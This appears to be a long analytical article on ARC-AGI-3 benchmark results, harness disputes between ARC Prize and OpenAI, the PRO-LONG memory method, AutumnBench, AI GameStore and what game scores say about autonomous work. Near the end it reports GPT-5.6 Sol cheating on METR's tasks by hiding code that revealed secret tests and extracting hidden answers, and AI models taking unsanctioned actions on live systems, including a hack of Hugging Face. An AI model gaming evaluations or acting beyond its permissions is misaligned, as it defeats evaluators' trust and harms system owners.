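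The Decoder reports that Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses that are built specifically to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that the provider did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and offers to all its customers. This standard allows OpenAI's two settings but not the Duke harness.

Chollet acknowledged that letting each provider use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. The Decoder read his reply as conceding that the official test had disadvantaged OpenAI. The dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

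### Astra with both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, at all six of the model's reasoning settings. For Astra, the adapter's memory features were retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning setting | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
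| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At maximum reasoning effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. With reasoning switched off, it raised the score by more than 61 points and halved the cost. TNW pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The small differences among the adapter scores probably mean little, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

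Across the public and semi-private games, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting with both harnesses. ARC Prize also found that, on those combinations, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

The adapter supplies memory but no strategies for the games, so Astra's scores with it imply that Astra could work out nearly all of the games itself. They also imply that Astra often failed with the Standard harness because it lost track of what it had learned. Such failures lower the score sharply because later levels count for more, so a model that gets stuck halfway through a six-level game can score at most 29% on it.

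Memory features do not produce high scores without a capable model. Sol had retained reasoning and compaction too, but it scored only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored over 96% on the semi-private games at every reasoning setting. The two sets differ in difficulty, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of almost 60 points.

The results with reasoning switched off are the hardest to explain. This is one of the settings where the adapter helped most, even though Astra should have had no private reasoning for it to preserve. Compaction may account for much of the gain, or the adapter may preserve something else useful. ARC Prize's figures do not separate the effects of the two features.

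The loss of private reasoning may also explain why Astra did better with the Standard harness at the "none" setting than at "low". At "none", the model can't reason privately, so it may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At "low", it may do that thinking in private, which the harness then discards. This is only a guess, but it would fit the high cost of the run without reasoning.

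### Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra

Later models from three companies show a similar gap. The table's Standard scores for the three newer models come from Faisal, as do the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize's *Results* confirms those two adapter scores but doesn't state which harness produced them. It also lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is probably an adapter score too.

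| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, maximum setting | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 16.5 points |

Faisal's Standard score for Fable 5.2 is slightly higher than the 79% the blogger thezvi reported. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter, but the press at first reported that score without explaining the test conditions.

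The models' adapter scores are all within 2.5 points, while their Standard scores range from 49.8% to 81.2%. Argon solves almost all the games when it can use Google's memory features, so its low Standard score does not mean that it is bad at working them out. It does much worse than Fable 5.2 when it has to rely on its own notes. The Standard harness can still separate the leading models, but now largely by how well they decide what to write down.

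### Searching the full history with code

Neither Provider Adapter scores nor Standard scores show what a model could do with a complete record of the game. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. The researchers are at Duke and received some of their computing resources from ARC Prize, which describes the project as an early partner in looking for weaknesses in the benchmark. According to Faisal, the paper won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize 2026.

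PRO-LONG adds only a text log to an ordinary coding agent (a language model that can run programs and edit files). After every move, the software records the move's number, the level, the attempt, the score, the model's plan in brief, the move itself and the resulting board. It never shortens or summarises the log, which in one game grew to more than 320,000 lines. The model decides when to search the log and what to look for.

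Fox and colleagues give an example from the seventh level of s5i5, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had written its own simulation of the game:

1. The model wrote a program that read its past moves from the file and ran them through the simulation.
2. The program compared each predicted board with the board that the game had actually produced.
3. Where the two differed, the model revised the rule that it had got wrong.

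A model with only a summary can't make this comparison, because it no longer has the original boards. The comparison also uses no moves in the game.

Fox and colleagues measured the file's effect by running the same coding agent without it. GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% on the public games without the file and 41.2% with it. Its official score was 0.43%, but that test used different games and a harness in which the model left itself no notes. Across three leading models, the file raised scores by an average of 18 points.

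Much of the benefit depended on being able to search the file with code:

| What GPT-5.5 could do with the file | Score |
|---|---|
| Read it | 23.1% |
| Also search it for text patterns | 27.2% |
| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit its own files | 41.2% |

The model scored no higher with a full record that it could only read than with coding tools and no record. Once it had both the record and the tools, its own notes added little. When the researchers deleted all of the model's other files after every call, its score fell by half a point with PRO-LONG and by four points without it. PRO-LONG also scored slightly higher, though within the margin of error, when they cut the recent text the model could keep in view to about a quarter of the original amount.

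The file helped most in games where the current board does not show everything that matters. In m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that searched for routes of more than 50 moves, and the model scored 100% in all five runs with PRO-LONG but averaged 34.2% without it. In cd82, the game with the bucket and paint, GPT-5.5 did well with or without the file, because most of the puzzle is visible on the board.

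More elaborate harnesses had little or no advantage over PRO-LONG. With Opus 4.6, PRO-LONG scored 42.4%, about three points more than a harness in which one agent directs four others. With GPT-5.5, a harness called WorldModeler scored 45.1%, four points more than PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. WorldModeler's instructions are around 600 lines long, compared with about 30 for PRO-LONG.

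PRO-LONG's best result, 97.4% with Fable 5, comes from the public games, which were released before the model. Fox and colleagues kept the better of two attempts at each game they repeated, while ARC Prize's human testers had only one attempt. The average for a single attempt was 94.6%. Each attempt could use up to 2,000 moves, and the official limit of five times the human number of moves did not apply. The 97.4% therefore measures what a strong model can do with code, a complete record and sometimes a second try, not how well it would do alone on games that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen.

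Choosing the best of several attempts can raise scores substantially. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% on an average run and 60.1% when the researchers took its best result out of five for each game.

Fox and colleagues developed PRO-LONG for benchmarks, but its method is not specific to ARC-AGI-3. They also tried it on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the run. Over five consecutive games, GPT-5.6's best progress score averaged 24.5% when it could search the record of its earlier games, compared with 13.5% without the record. The record therefore seems to be a useful general form of memory, although under ARC Prize's rules the system still belongs on the community leaderboard.

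### The 2026 offline competition

Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 competition could build any harness but not use the large commercial models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $850,000 in prizes, including $700,000 for the first entry to score 100%. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that nobody claimed the $700,000.

ARC Prize described an earlier version of Tufa's system, called The Duck, after it took first place in an interim round that ended on 30 June. The final version may differ. The June version ran Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and worked like this:

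1. The software turns the state of the game into variables in a live Python session.
2. The model looks at the board as a picture, as rows of characters or through a tool that picks out regions, whichever suits the situation.
3. It reasons, runs code, makes a move and looks at the result.
4. When the conversation gets too long, the software deletes the oldest messages and keeps the instructions and recent history.

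Step 4 is much like the deletion that OpenAI complained about. It may do less harm here, because variables in a live Python session normally survive when the conversation is cut. The model could store a rule or a map there and read it later.

Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools reduced the model's performance, and that the model did better when it improvised its own. The team attributed its gains to using images and to better underlying models. The third-place entrant had built software to propose several moves, score them and fall back on safe ones when the model was unsure, but the best run likewise had all of it switched off.

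ARC Prize's account does not include a measure of how much the tools hurt, so the finding is suggestive at best. A tool can also help one model and hinder another. The second-placed team, Reki, kept some hand-written rules, including one that stops the system from clicking on object types that never react. But PRO-LONG's results make Tufa's claim more believable, because they also show a simple harness doing about as well as elaborate ones. Both teams still supplied a lot themselves, including a Python session and a convenient form of the game state.

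Tufa's system scored 72.56%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness, but this does not show that a small open model is better than Astra at learning new games. Tufa's team had months to prepare the system for games of this kind, and the system could run code. Its score is evidence of how well specialists can equip a system for hidden games when they know the format, while the Standard harness is supposed to test a model without that help.

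### Whether a model should manage its own memory

ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage with the Standard harness. It points out that this harness supplies all the information a player needs and lets the model decide what to preserve. On this view, deciding what to remember is part of intelligence, so a system that fails because it took poor notes has failed at something important. Using one interface also allows fair comparisons between providers.

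OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that the most informative settings are the ones people use. A customer who gives Astra a long task in an OpenAI product gets retained reasoning and compaction, so a test that removes them measures a version of the system that few people will use.

The comparison with human testers supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give people and AI systems the same procedure. Its human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The Standard harness deletes a model's private reasoning after every move, as if a person forgot their thoughts after each key press and remembered only what they had said aloud.

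A low Standard score is weak evidence that a model learns new games less efficiently than people do, because the model must also adapt to an awkward interface, a demand the human testers did not face. ARC Prize can respond that a model is free to put its reasoning in the visible reply, and that Astra's detailed notes helped it make considerable progress. The Standard setup is a fair test of whether a system can adapt to such an interface.

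Where a model ends and its harness begins is also partly a commercial decision by the provider. Even at launch, ARC Prize accepted that a model might use tools behind its provider's interface, hidden from outsiders, and expected the best general ideas from harnesses to move there. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this had already happened with chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as an outside technique for GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If a provider built retained reasoning into its models' interface and customers couldn't switch it off, scores from the Standard harness would presumably reflect that too.

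The best argument for keeping the Standard harness is that anyone can read the notes a model writes with it, as ARC Prize did with Astra's. With the adapter, even ARC Prize cannot see the preserved reasoning. Chollet's rule allows only features that the provider did not develop for the benchmark, but an outsider cannot check whether a provider used similar games to train its model to write summaries.

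The Provider Adapter score is the better guide to whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game from few moves, because in that setup the model's memory is closer to a human player's. The Standard score is more useful for predicting how the model performs without that memory, when it has to rely on what it wrote down.

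## Other games with hidden rules

Other research groups have built tests in which an AI system must work out how a game behaves while playing it. Models released up to February 2026 did much worse than people on two of these tests, AutumnBench and AI GameStore, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. The best ARC-AGI-3 score with the Standard harness has since risen from 0.5% to about 80%. Nobody seems to have published results for the newer models on AutumnBench or AI GameStore, so it is unclear whether their progress extends beyond ARC Prize's games.

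### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Reinforcement learning normally produces a specialist. A program plays one game millions of times, receives a reward when it succeeds, and ends up with a strategy that may be useless if the rules change. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an exception, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), which could adapt to an unfamiliar task within a few attempts. DeepMind trained it on computer-generated tasks:

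1. A program creates a task by combining a three-dimensional world, a game with a goal and, in some cases, other players. DeepMind had introduced this system, XLand, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). The version for AdA adds rules about how objects change. In an invented example, a black cube and a yellow ball might turn into a purple pyramid when they touch.
2. AdA gets one or more attempts at the task and receives a reward only if it meets the goal. The world resets between attempts, but AdA's memory does not.
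3. Training adjusts AdA's weights to earn more reward, and the program creates another task with different rules.

The rules for combining objects can change between tasks, so AdA gains little by memorising that a cube and a ball make a pyramid. It does better by learning how to discover the rules. If the goal requires a pyramid and there is none in sight, AdA can use its first attempt to push objects together, remember which pair worked, and go straight to that pair on its second attempt. Language models adapt to the ARC-AGI-3 games in a similar way, using the text of the session as their memory.

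However, the new tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. AdA had practised in a vast number of worlds where objects transform each other, so it had learned what kind of experiment to try. That practice might not help in a world with a different kind of rule. In Chollet's terms, AdA had much relevant experience, and its test tasks, though new, probably had low generalisation difficulty. The same doubt applies to language models whose developers may have trained them on thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3.

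### The case for newly invented games

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which Chollet co-wrote, proposes a kind of test meant to avoid this problem. The test would measure how quickly a system can build a world model through its own experiments. A world model is a player's internal picture of an environment's objects, rules and causes, which lets the player work out what would happen after a given move.

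They argue that existing tests rarely do this. Programs that play Go or StarCraft practise for millions or billions of steps in an environment that never changes. Some tests alter the colours or starting positions but keep the rules. Others hide the rules, as AdA's tasks could, but often use fairly simple games. Most tests also record only how well a system performs, not how its understanding develops. Ying and colleagues define a "novel game" as one in which the rules, the goal or the properties of objects are hidden or change during play, and the player has only a limited number of moves to discover them.

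They describe this process of discovery with Bayes' rule:

P(rule | observation) ∝ P(observation | rule) × P(rule)

The probability of a rule after an observation is proportional to how well the rule predicted the observation, multiplied by how plausible the rule was beforehand.

Suppose a player presses the right arrow and a blue cell moves left. The controls may be reversed, or the cell may move in a random direction at every step. The player considers these explanations equally likely at first. Reversed controls would certainly have moved the cell left, while random movement would have done so one time in four. The odds are now four to one in favour of reversed controls, a probability of 80%.

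Pressing the arrow again might show whether the key moved the cell, but doing nothing for one step certainly will, because the cell will then move only if it moves on its own. Ying and colleagues believe that people learn from so little experience partly because they choose informative experiments like this one, starting in infancy. People also begin with good guesses about which rules are plausible, from their general knowledge of physics and other games.

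### How AutumnBench works

AutumnBench separates learning how a world works from winning a game in it. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built it from 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 by 16 cells. They call the general procedure WorldTest:

1. The player learns what kind of question will follow, but not the question itself.
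2. The player explores the world without a goal or a score. It can press arrow keys, click on cells, wait, or reset the world to its starting state, and it can continue for as long as it likes.
3. When the player chooses to move on, the software sets a problem in the same world or an altered version of it.

Each world has three kinds of problem, which makes 129 problems in total. An invented example is a world in which a plant grows by one cell when the player waters it, but only while the sun is up.

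- In a prediction problem, the player watches a recording of someone watering the plant by day and by night. Part of the picture is covered towards the end, and the player has to pick the correct final state from six options.
- In a change-detection problem, the player acts in a world where one rule changes partway through. The plant might begin to grow at night too, and the player has to name the first step at which this became visible.
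- In a planning problem, the player has to reach a given arrangement, such as a plant exactly three cells high, and can no longer reset the world.

A player who waters the plant at every step will often make it grow without noticing that the sun matters. In a game that rewards tall plants, that player could win often despite this gap in their knowledge. The prediction problem would expose the gap because the recording includes watering at night. Claude Opus 4.7 similarly finished a level of an ARC-AGI-3 game with a false theory about what clicking did. ARC-AGI-3 would reveal such a mistake only if a later level depended on it.

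Players in AutumnBench explore without a goal, so they do not know which facts the problem will require. This means they cannot ignore whatever seems irrelevant, as someone trying to win could.

### What AutumnBench found

The first five models in the table date from 2025, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026. The last row shows what a player can achieve without learning anything.

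| Player | Prediction | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
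| Random guesses or moves | 16.7% | not stated | 39.9% | not stated |

Warrier and colleagues report a human score of 90.2%, based on the 80th-percentile score on each problem rather than the average. They recruited 517 people online and collected 20 human attempts at each problem, compared with one from each model. Many participants seemed to make little effort, so the researchers treated the 80th-percentile score as that of an average engaged person. A pass-or-fail problem therefore counts as solved if at least five of the 20 human attempts succeed. If all 20 people guessed at random among the six options in a prediction problem, at least five would be right about 23% of the time.

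The 90.2% therefore measures what a capable minority can do on each problem. People probably did better than the models by any reasonable measure, but the published comparison overstates the gap, much as "Humans score 100%" did for ARC-AGI-3.

The random player's results show that reaching a goal does not prove understanding. Given 1,000 moves, it solved planning problems 39.9% of the time, more often than five of the six models. The models probably made far fewer moves, which would favor the random player. But AutumnBench does not count moves, so its scores do not separate lucky successes from planned ones. ARC Prize screened its games against random play and made the number of moves part of the score.

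Change detection was the hardest task for most models, although its scoring is lenient towards late answers. If the rule changes at step 20 and the player names step 40, the player gets 71% of the credit, and a very late answer earns about 20%. Naming a step well before the change earns nothing. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 9.5%, so it must have scored zero on more than half of these problems, either by naming a step much too early or by never giving a valid answer. Opus 4.6 did much better than the older models on the other two tasks but no better than o3 or Gemini 2.5 Flash on this one.

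### How the models explored

Warrier and colleagues also examined what players did before the problems appeared. People used the reset button in all 43 worlds, while Claude 4 Sonnet never used it in 31 of them. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as a scientist might rerun an experiment with one change. Their moves before and after overlapped by 64% on average, compared with 19% to 36% for the models.

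That overlap may be partly an artefact of how the software recorded pauses. The worlds ran in real time for people, at three to eight steps per second, and the software recorded a waiting move whenever someone paused. Two stretches of play that both contain long pauses will therefore look alike even if the person was not repeating an experiment. Models had no time limit and waited only when they selected that move. Pauses do not explain the difference in how often players used the reset button, though Warrier and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that resetting improves scores.

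Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one world show how a badly chosen experiment can lead to a wrong conclusion. The world contained a single blue cell. Claude pressed the right arrow, saw the cell move left and suspected that the controls were reversed. After trying the other keys, it concluded that the left arrow moved the cell right and all the others moved it left. According to its notes, it also tested whether the cell ever moved by itself, but it used a command meant for stepping through recordings instead of the waiting move. It saw no change and concluded that nothing moved automatically. In the recording that followed, the cell moved at the first step without a key press. Claude noticed this but went on to look for a regular pattern, although Warrier and colleagues class the world as random.

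On average, the five older models triggered between 69% and 83% of the rules in each world's program, while people triggered 92.5%. This gap is much smaller than the gap in scores. So although models that triggered more rules tended to score higher, much of the models' difficulty probably lay in drawing the right conclusions from what they had seen. Warrier and colleagues describe the same problem in the prediction tasks, where models sometimes recognised that the recording contradicted their rules but still answered according to those rules.

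A player can understand the world and still score low. Warrier and colleagues gave a search program the true rules of every world, but it could plan only ten moves ahead and scored below the human composite on all three tasks. A model might likewise know the rules and fail to plan with them.

The scores are also uncertain because each model tried each problem only once. On a subset of problems from eight of the worlds, Claude 4 Sonnet's average ranged from 6% to 26% depending on how the instructions were worded. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, although no change in wording brought a model close to the human score.

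### Popular games rebuilt by AI

AI GameStore begins with games that people already enjoy. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, argue that the best test of general intelligence would be every game that people could invent for one another, because games exercise so many of the skills that people need in life. As a first step, they produced 100 games in the following way:

1. They collected thousands of titles from the charts of Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, and kept those with high ratings and at least 10,000 reviews.
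2. A language model picked out games that a person could play in a few minutes and that needed little specialist knowledge.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each game from a description, and automated tests looked for bugs.
4. A researcher played the result and asked for changes in plain English, in about five rounds per game.

The whole process takes about half an hour per game, so the researchers can keep adding to the collection. They released ten of the games and keep the other 90 private.

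People can also ask for variants with new rules. In one of the adapted games, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a platform. In a variant, the cat can leave its platform to chase the mouse, but only if it can see the mouse. Two students proposed variants of 30 games. These variants are the games in AI GameStore closest to the novel games of the 2025 proposal, but the researchers did not test the models on them.

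For the human comparison, 106 people recruited online each played ten games for two minutes per game. The seven models, all from 2025, also had two minutes of game time per game, but the game paused every second while they chose their next moves. With these pauses, most of their games took at least 20 minutes of real time. The models received a description of the game and recent screenshots, and could keep notes.

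The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 8.3% of the human median across the 100 games. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7.5%. The differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. These figures are geometric means, which weigh failures heavily. A model that scored 1% on a third of the games and 25% on the rest would have an ordinary average of 17% but a geometric mean of 8.5%. The real results were roughly similar, with models making almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games and usually reaching 10% to 30% of the human score in the others.

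Three of the researchers rated how much each game requires each of seven abilities. The table groups the games by the ability each requires most and gives the combined score of all seven models.

| Main ability | Games | Score relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5% |
| Timing and coordination | 38 | 8.3% |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9% |
| No single main ability | 29 | 4.7% |
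| Learning hidden rules | 3 | 4.2% |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6% |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4% |

In AI GameStore, the models did worse on games that mainly require learning hidden rules than on the collection as a whole. This fits the AutumnBench results, but there are only three such games. The average game scored 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5 for how much players must discover hidden rules, and the models had a description to start from. AI GameStore therefore mostly tests whether a model can play a simple game after reading about it.

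The models' poor results are surprising for that reason. In a game based on Water Sort, where players pour coloured liquids between tubes, GPT-5.2 kept attempting pours the game did not allow. In a game based on Angry Birds, it often fired horizontally, ignoring gravity, and sometimes away from the target. The models did about as badly in games that required little timing, so slow reactions do not explain the low scores. Trouble reading the screen probably explains part of the problem, as it did in the picture version of ConceptARC.

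Ying and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the ten public games, running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It scored 12.5% of the human median. Opus 4.5 had scored 5.9% on the same games with the standard software. The researchers treat the result as evidence that better software can change a score considerably, but they also changed the model, so readers can't tell which change mattered more.

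### What familiar games can measure

It is much harder to tell what a model learned during play if it already knew about the game. GPT-5.6 Sol could finish Pokémon FireRed but did badly on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI blamed the poor result on how memory was handled. A model has probably also read the many Pokémon guides that players have published, while the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games had no guide.

NetHack, which the benchmark BALROG uses to test language models, has the same problem. It generates a new dungeon for each game, but its monsters, items and rules stay the same, and fans have documented them in detail. Warrier and colleagues warn that a memorised strategy can produce a high score on this type of benchmark. A comparison within one game is more informative. GPT-5.6 made more progress in NetHack when PRO-LONG let it search a record of its earlier games. Its knowledge from training was the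 same with and without the record, so the gain must have come from access to the record.

The surrounding software also makes scores hard to interpret, since it may read the screen for the model or restate its goals. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning that a tester can switch on and off. Switching them can show what the software adds, but the six games are popular, and this method can't show how much the model had already learned about them in training.

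Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes contests in chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their roles. A model knows the rules of poker before it starts, but it still has to learn how its opponents play and adapt to them.

Researchers can also measure improvement by having a model play the same game repeatedly. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. A model plays ten times, and only the better of the last two results counts, so the model can use the first eight games to experiment. According to Epoch AI, notes are the model's only way to keep specific information after the software condenses a long session. As of July 2026, there was little evidence that models learned from experience in this game. AdA improved from one attempt to the next because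 its training rewarded this, and a language model doesn't get that training just by having a place to write notes.

### Comparison with ARC-AGI-3

Claude Opus 4.6 is the only model with results on all three of the main tests:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Human reference | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% | 100% for matching the median successful player's moves | hidden games, Standard harness |
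| AutumnBench | 39.9% | 90.2% for the 80th-percentile composite | one attempt per problem |
| AI GameStore | 12.5% | 100% for the median player | ten public games, Claude Code |

Opus 4.6 scored well below people on these tests in early 2026, but the size of the gap depends mostly on the scoring. AutumnBench gives full credit for a lucky guess among six options, while ARC-AGI-3 squares the penalty for extra moves and gives most of its weight to later levels. Because of these differences, the model's 80 times higher score on AutumnBench doesn't measure how much easier that test was for it.

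The groups agree more usefully about how models fail. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 noticed what a move did without understanding its purpose, and that Opus could accept a false theory because it had won. Warrier and colleagues used different environments and questions, and found that models ran too few informative experiments and kept rules that the evidence contradicted. The groups collected separate data but are not fully independent, since Chollet co-wrote the proposal whose criteria AutumnBench follows, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum worked on that proposal and on both of the other tests.

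AutumnBench also covers situations that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. In 17 of its worlds, the same move can have different results, and in 25 the world visibly changes while the player waits. A program that maps every state of a game, like the graph-based explorer in the ARC-AGI-3 preview, would have trouble with both. However, AutumnBench's worlds are more familiar than those of ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be. Its designers label 14 of them as mirroring a known board or puzzle game and six as resembling Atari games.

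The largest uncertainty is about the models released since the summer of 2026. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra made very large gains on ARC-AGI-3, but Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. If the new models have become better at learning unfamiliar rules in general, they should also do much better on AutumnBench, whose format their developers had less reason to train for. The change detection part would be the most informative. Opus 4.6 scored no higher on it than models from 2025, and it requires recognizing which beliefs new evidence has disproved, which Opus 4.8 still failed to do when it reached a new level in one ARC-AGI-3 game.

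## Whether the scores track autonomous work outside the tests

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take skilled people 12 hours, yet it scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. By December, two newer models had scored above 97% on its games, apparently using their providers' memory features. Each model then ran five small businesses, and all ten businesses lost money. ARC-AGI-3 exercises only some parts of autonomous work, which helps reconcile these results.

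### The parts of adaptive autonomy

Suppose a small grocery shop hands its ordering to an AI agent that has never dealt with the shop's software, suppliers or customers. The table shows what the agent would have to do and whether a player in ARC-AGI-3 has to do something similar.

| Ability | In the shop | In ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Trying out the software, asking suppliers for their terms | Yes |
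| Modelling | Working out that orders placed after noon arrive a day late | Yes, though a move always has the same effect in the same situation |
| Choosing goals | Deciding how much waste to accept in order to keep the shelves full | Partly: the player discovers a goal that the designers chose |
| Planning | Arranging deliveries around a holiday | Yes |
| Recovering from error | Dealing with 500 litres of milk ordered by mistake | Partly: the player has to drop wrong theories but can restart a level |
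| Retaining what was learned | Remembering next December what sold out this year | Only until the game ends |
| Acting over days | Keeping the orders going for months | No |
| Coping with chance and other agents | Responding to a heatwave or a rival's price cut | Hardly: nothing is random, and guards or patrols follow fixed rules |

*ARC-AGI-3* describes goal-setting as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions, and mentions the agent's "own intrinsic drive". This overstates how much goal-setting the games require, because the prompt tells the model to win and the designers have already decided what winning means. In the shop, the owner and the agent could reasonably disagree about how much waste is too much, and there would be no signal like a new level to settle the disagreement.

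The paper also argues that counting moves accounts for risk, since a player who makes fewer moves meets fewer hazards. But every move counts the same in the score. In the shop, many clicks are harmless but one wrong order can do a lot of damage, so an agent has to know which experiments are safe to try, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure.

### Learning for a session and learning for good

A model cannot carry what it learns in one ARC-AGI-3 game into the next, because its weights do not change and it starts each game without its notes from earlier ones. The human testers played about nine games in a session, so they could carry habits from earlier games into later ones.

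A developer can make a model's learning last by training it further or by using software that saves a record and gives it back to the model later. Saving a record is cheaper but less dependable. A searchable record helped GPT-5.6 in NetHack, but notes seem to have barely helped the models in Epoch AI's board-game test.

In ordinary use, people often supply context that the model doesn't retain. One user quoted by thezvi advises imagining that you woke up with no memory and asking what information and tools would be enough to do the job.

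An impressive case in The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) depends on the same kind of help. Claudio Reiter and Leon Busch, two entrepreneurs in Helsinki, built two automated biotech laboratories and then told an AI agent to manage construction of another. By their account, the agent is handling a budget of roughly $500,000, buying instruments and instructing contractors. This is far more open-ended than any ARC game. But Reiter says that he and Busch first "captured what we learned" from the earlier laboratories, so the agent started with the lessons of two finished projects, after the entrepreneurs had done much of the exploring.

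### A 12-hour horizon and a score near zero

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. A model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of two-day tasks has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The figure refers to human working time, so the model may finish much sooner.

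METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The median human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes, roughly a hundredth of that, and the model still failed almost every game. A time horizon therefore applies only to the kind of task that METR measured, which here was software work. The two tests differ in most respects that matter:

| | METR's software tasks | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
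| Goal | stated in the instructions | left for the player to discover |
| Useful knowledge | programming, which models have studied at length | Core Knowledge only |
| Extra attempts along the way | no effect on the result if the task gets done | each extra move can lower the score |
| Human comparison | people with relevant expertise | first-time players |

Like a programmer joining a new project, Opus 4.6 already knew the language, the usual tools and what error messages mean, and it could run its code to see whether it worked. ARC Prize thinks current systems need both knowledge of the field and exact feedback. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that automation will spread to other fields as companies pay to collect the data and build the checks, starting where the return is highest. If that is right, AI systems could take over a great deal of work without getting better at learning unfamiliar games.

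The test conditions also explain some of the gap. Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% on the public games when it could use code, had a complete record of its play and had a higher limit on moves. An agent on a software task normally has such tools.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a similar case in the summer. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto contrasts its score of 7.8% with OpenAI's statement that Sol had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, meaning it had carried out the later stages of that model's training. He cites ARC Prize's finding that Sol almost always worked out the main mechanics of a game but failed later, when it had to combine many things it had learned into a plan. A model can therefore learn a good deal and still score low, because the last levels carry the most weight.

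Time horizons have problems too. METR's (2026) estimate for Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which it detected more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The cheating makes the length of Sol's time horizon uncertain, but it doesn't suggest that Sol is helpless without step-by-step instructions.

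AI models took unsanctioned actions on live systems while the best ARC-AGI-3 scores were still in single digits. One was a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to slow its development of new frontier models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*.

A low ARC-AGI-3 score showed that a model had trouble learning an unfamiliar environment from scratch under tight conditions. It was not evidence that the model lacked autonomy in familiar settings, such as work with source code, servers and email, which are extensively documented. Finding out what a model can do in those settings requires testing it there.

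### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

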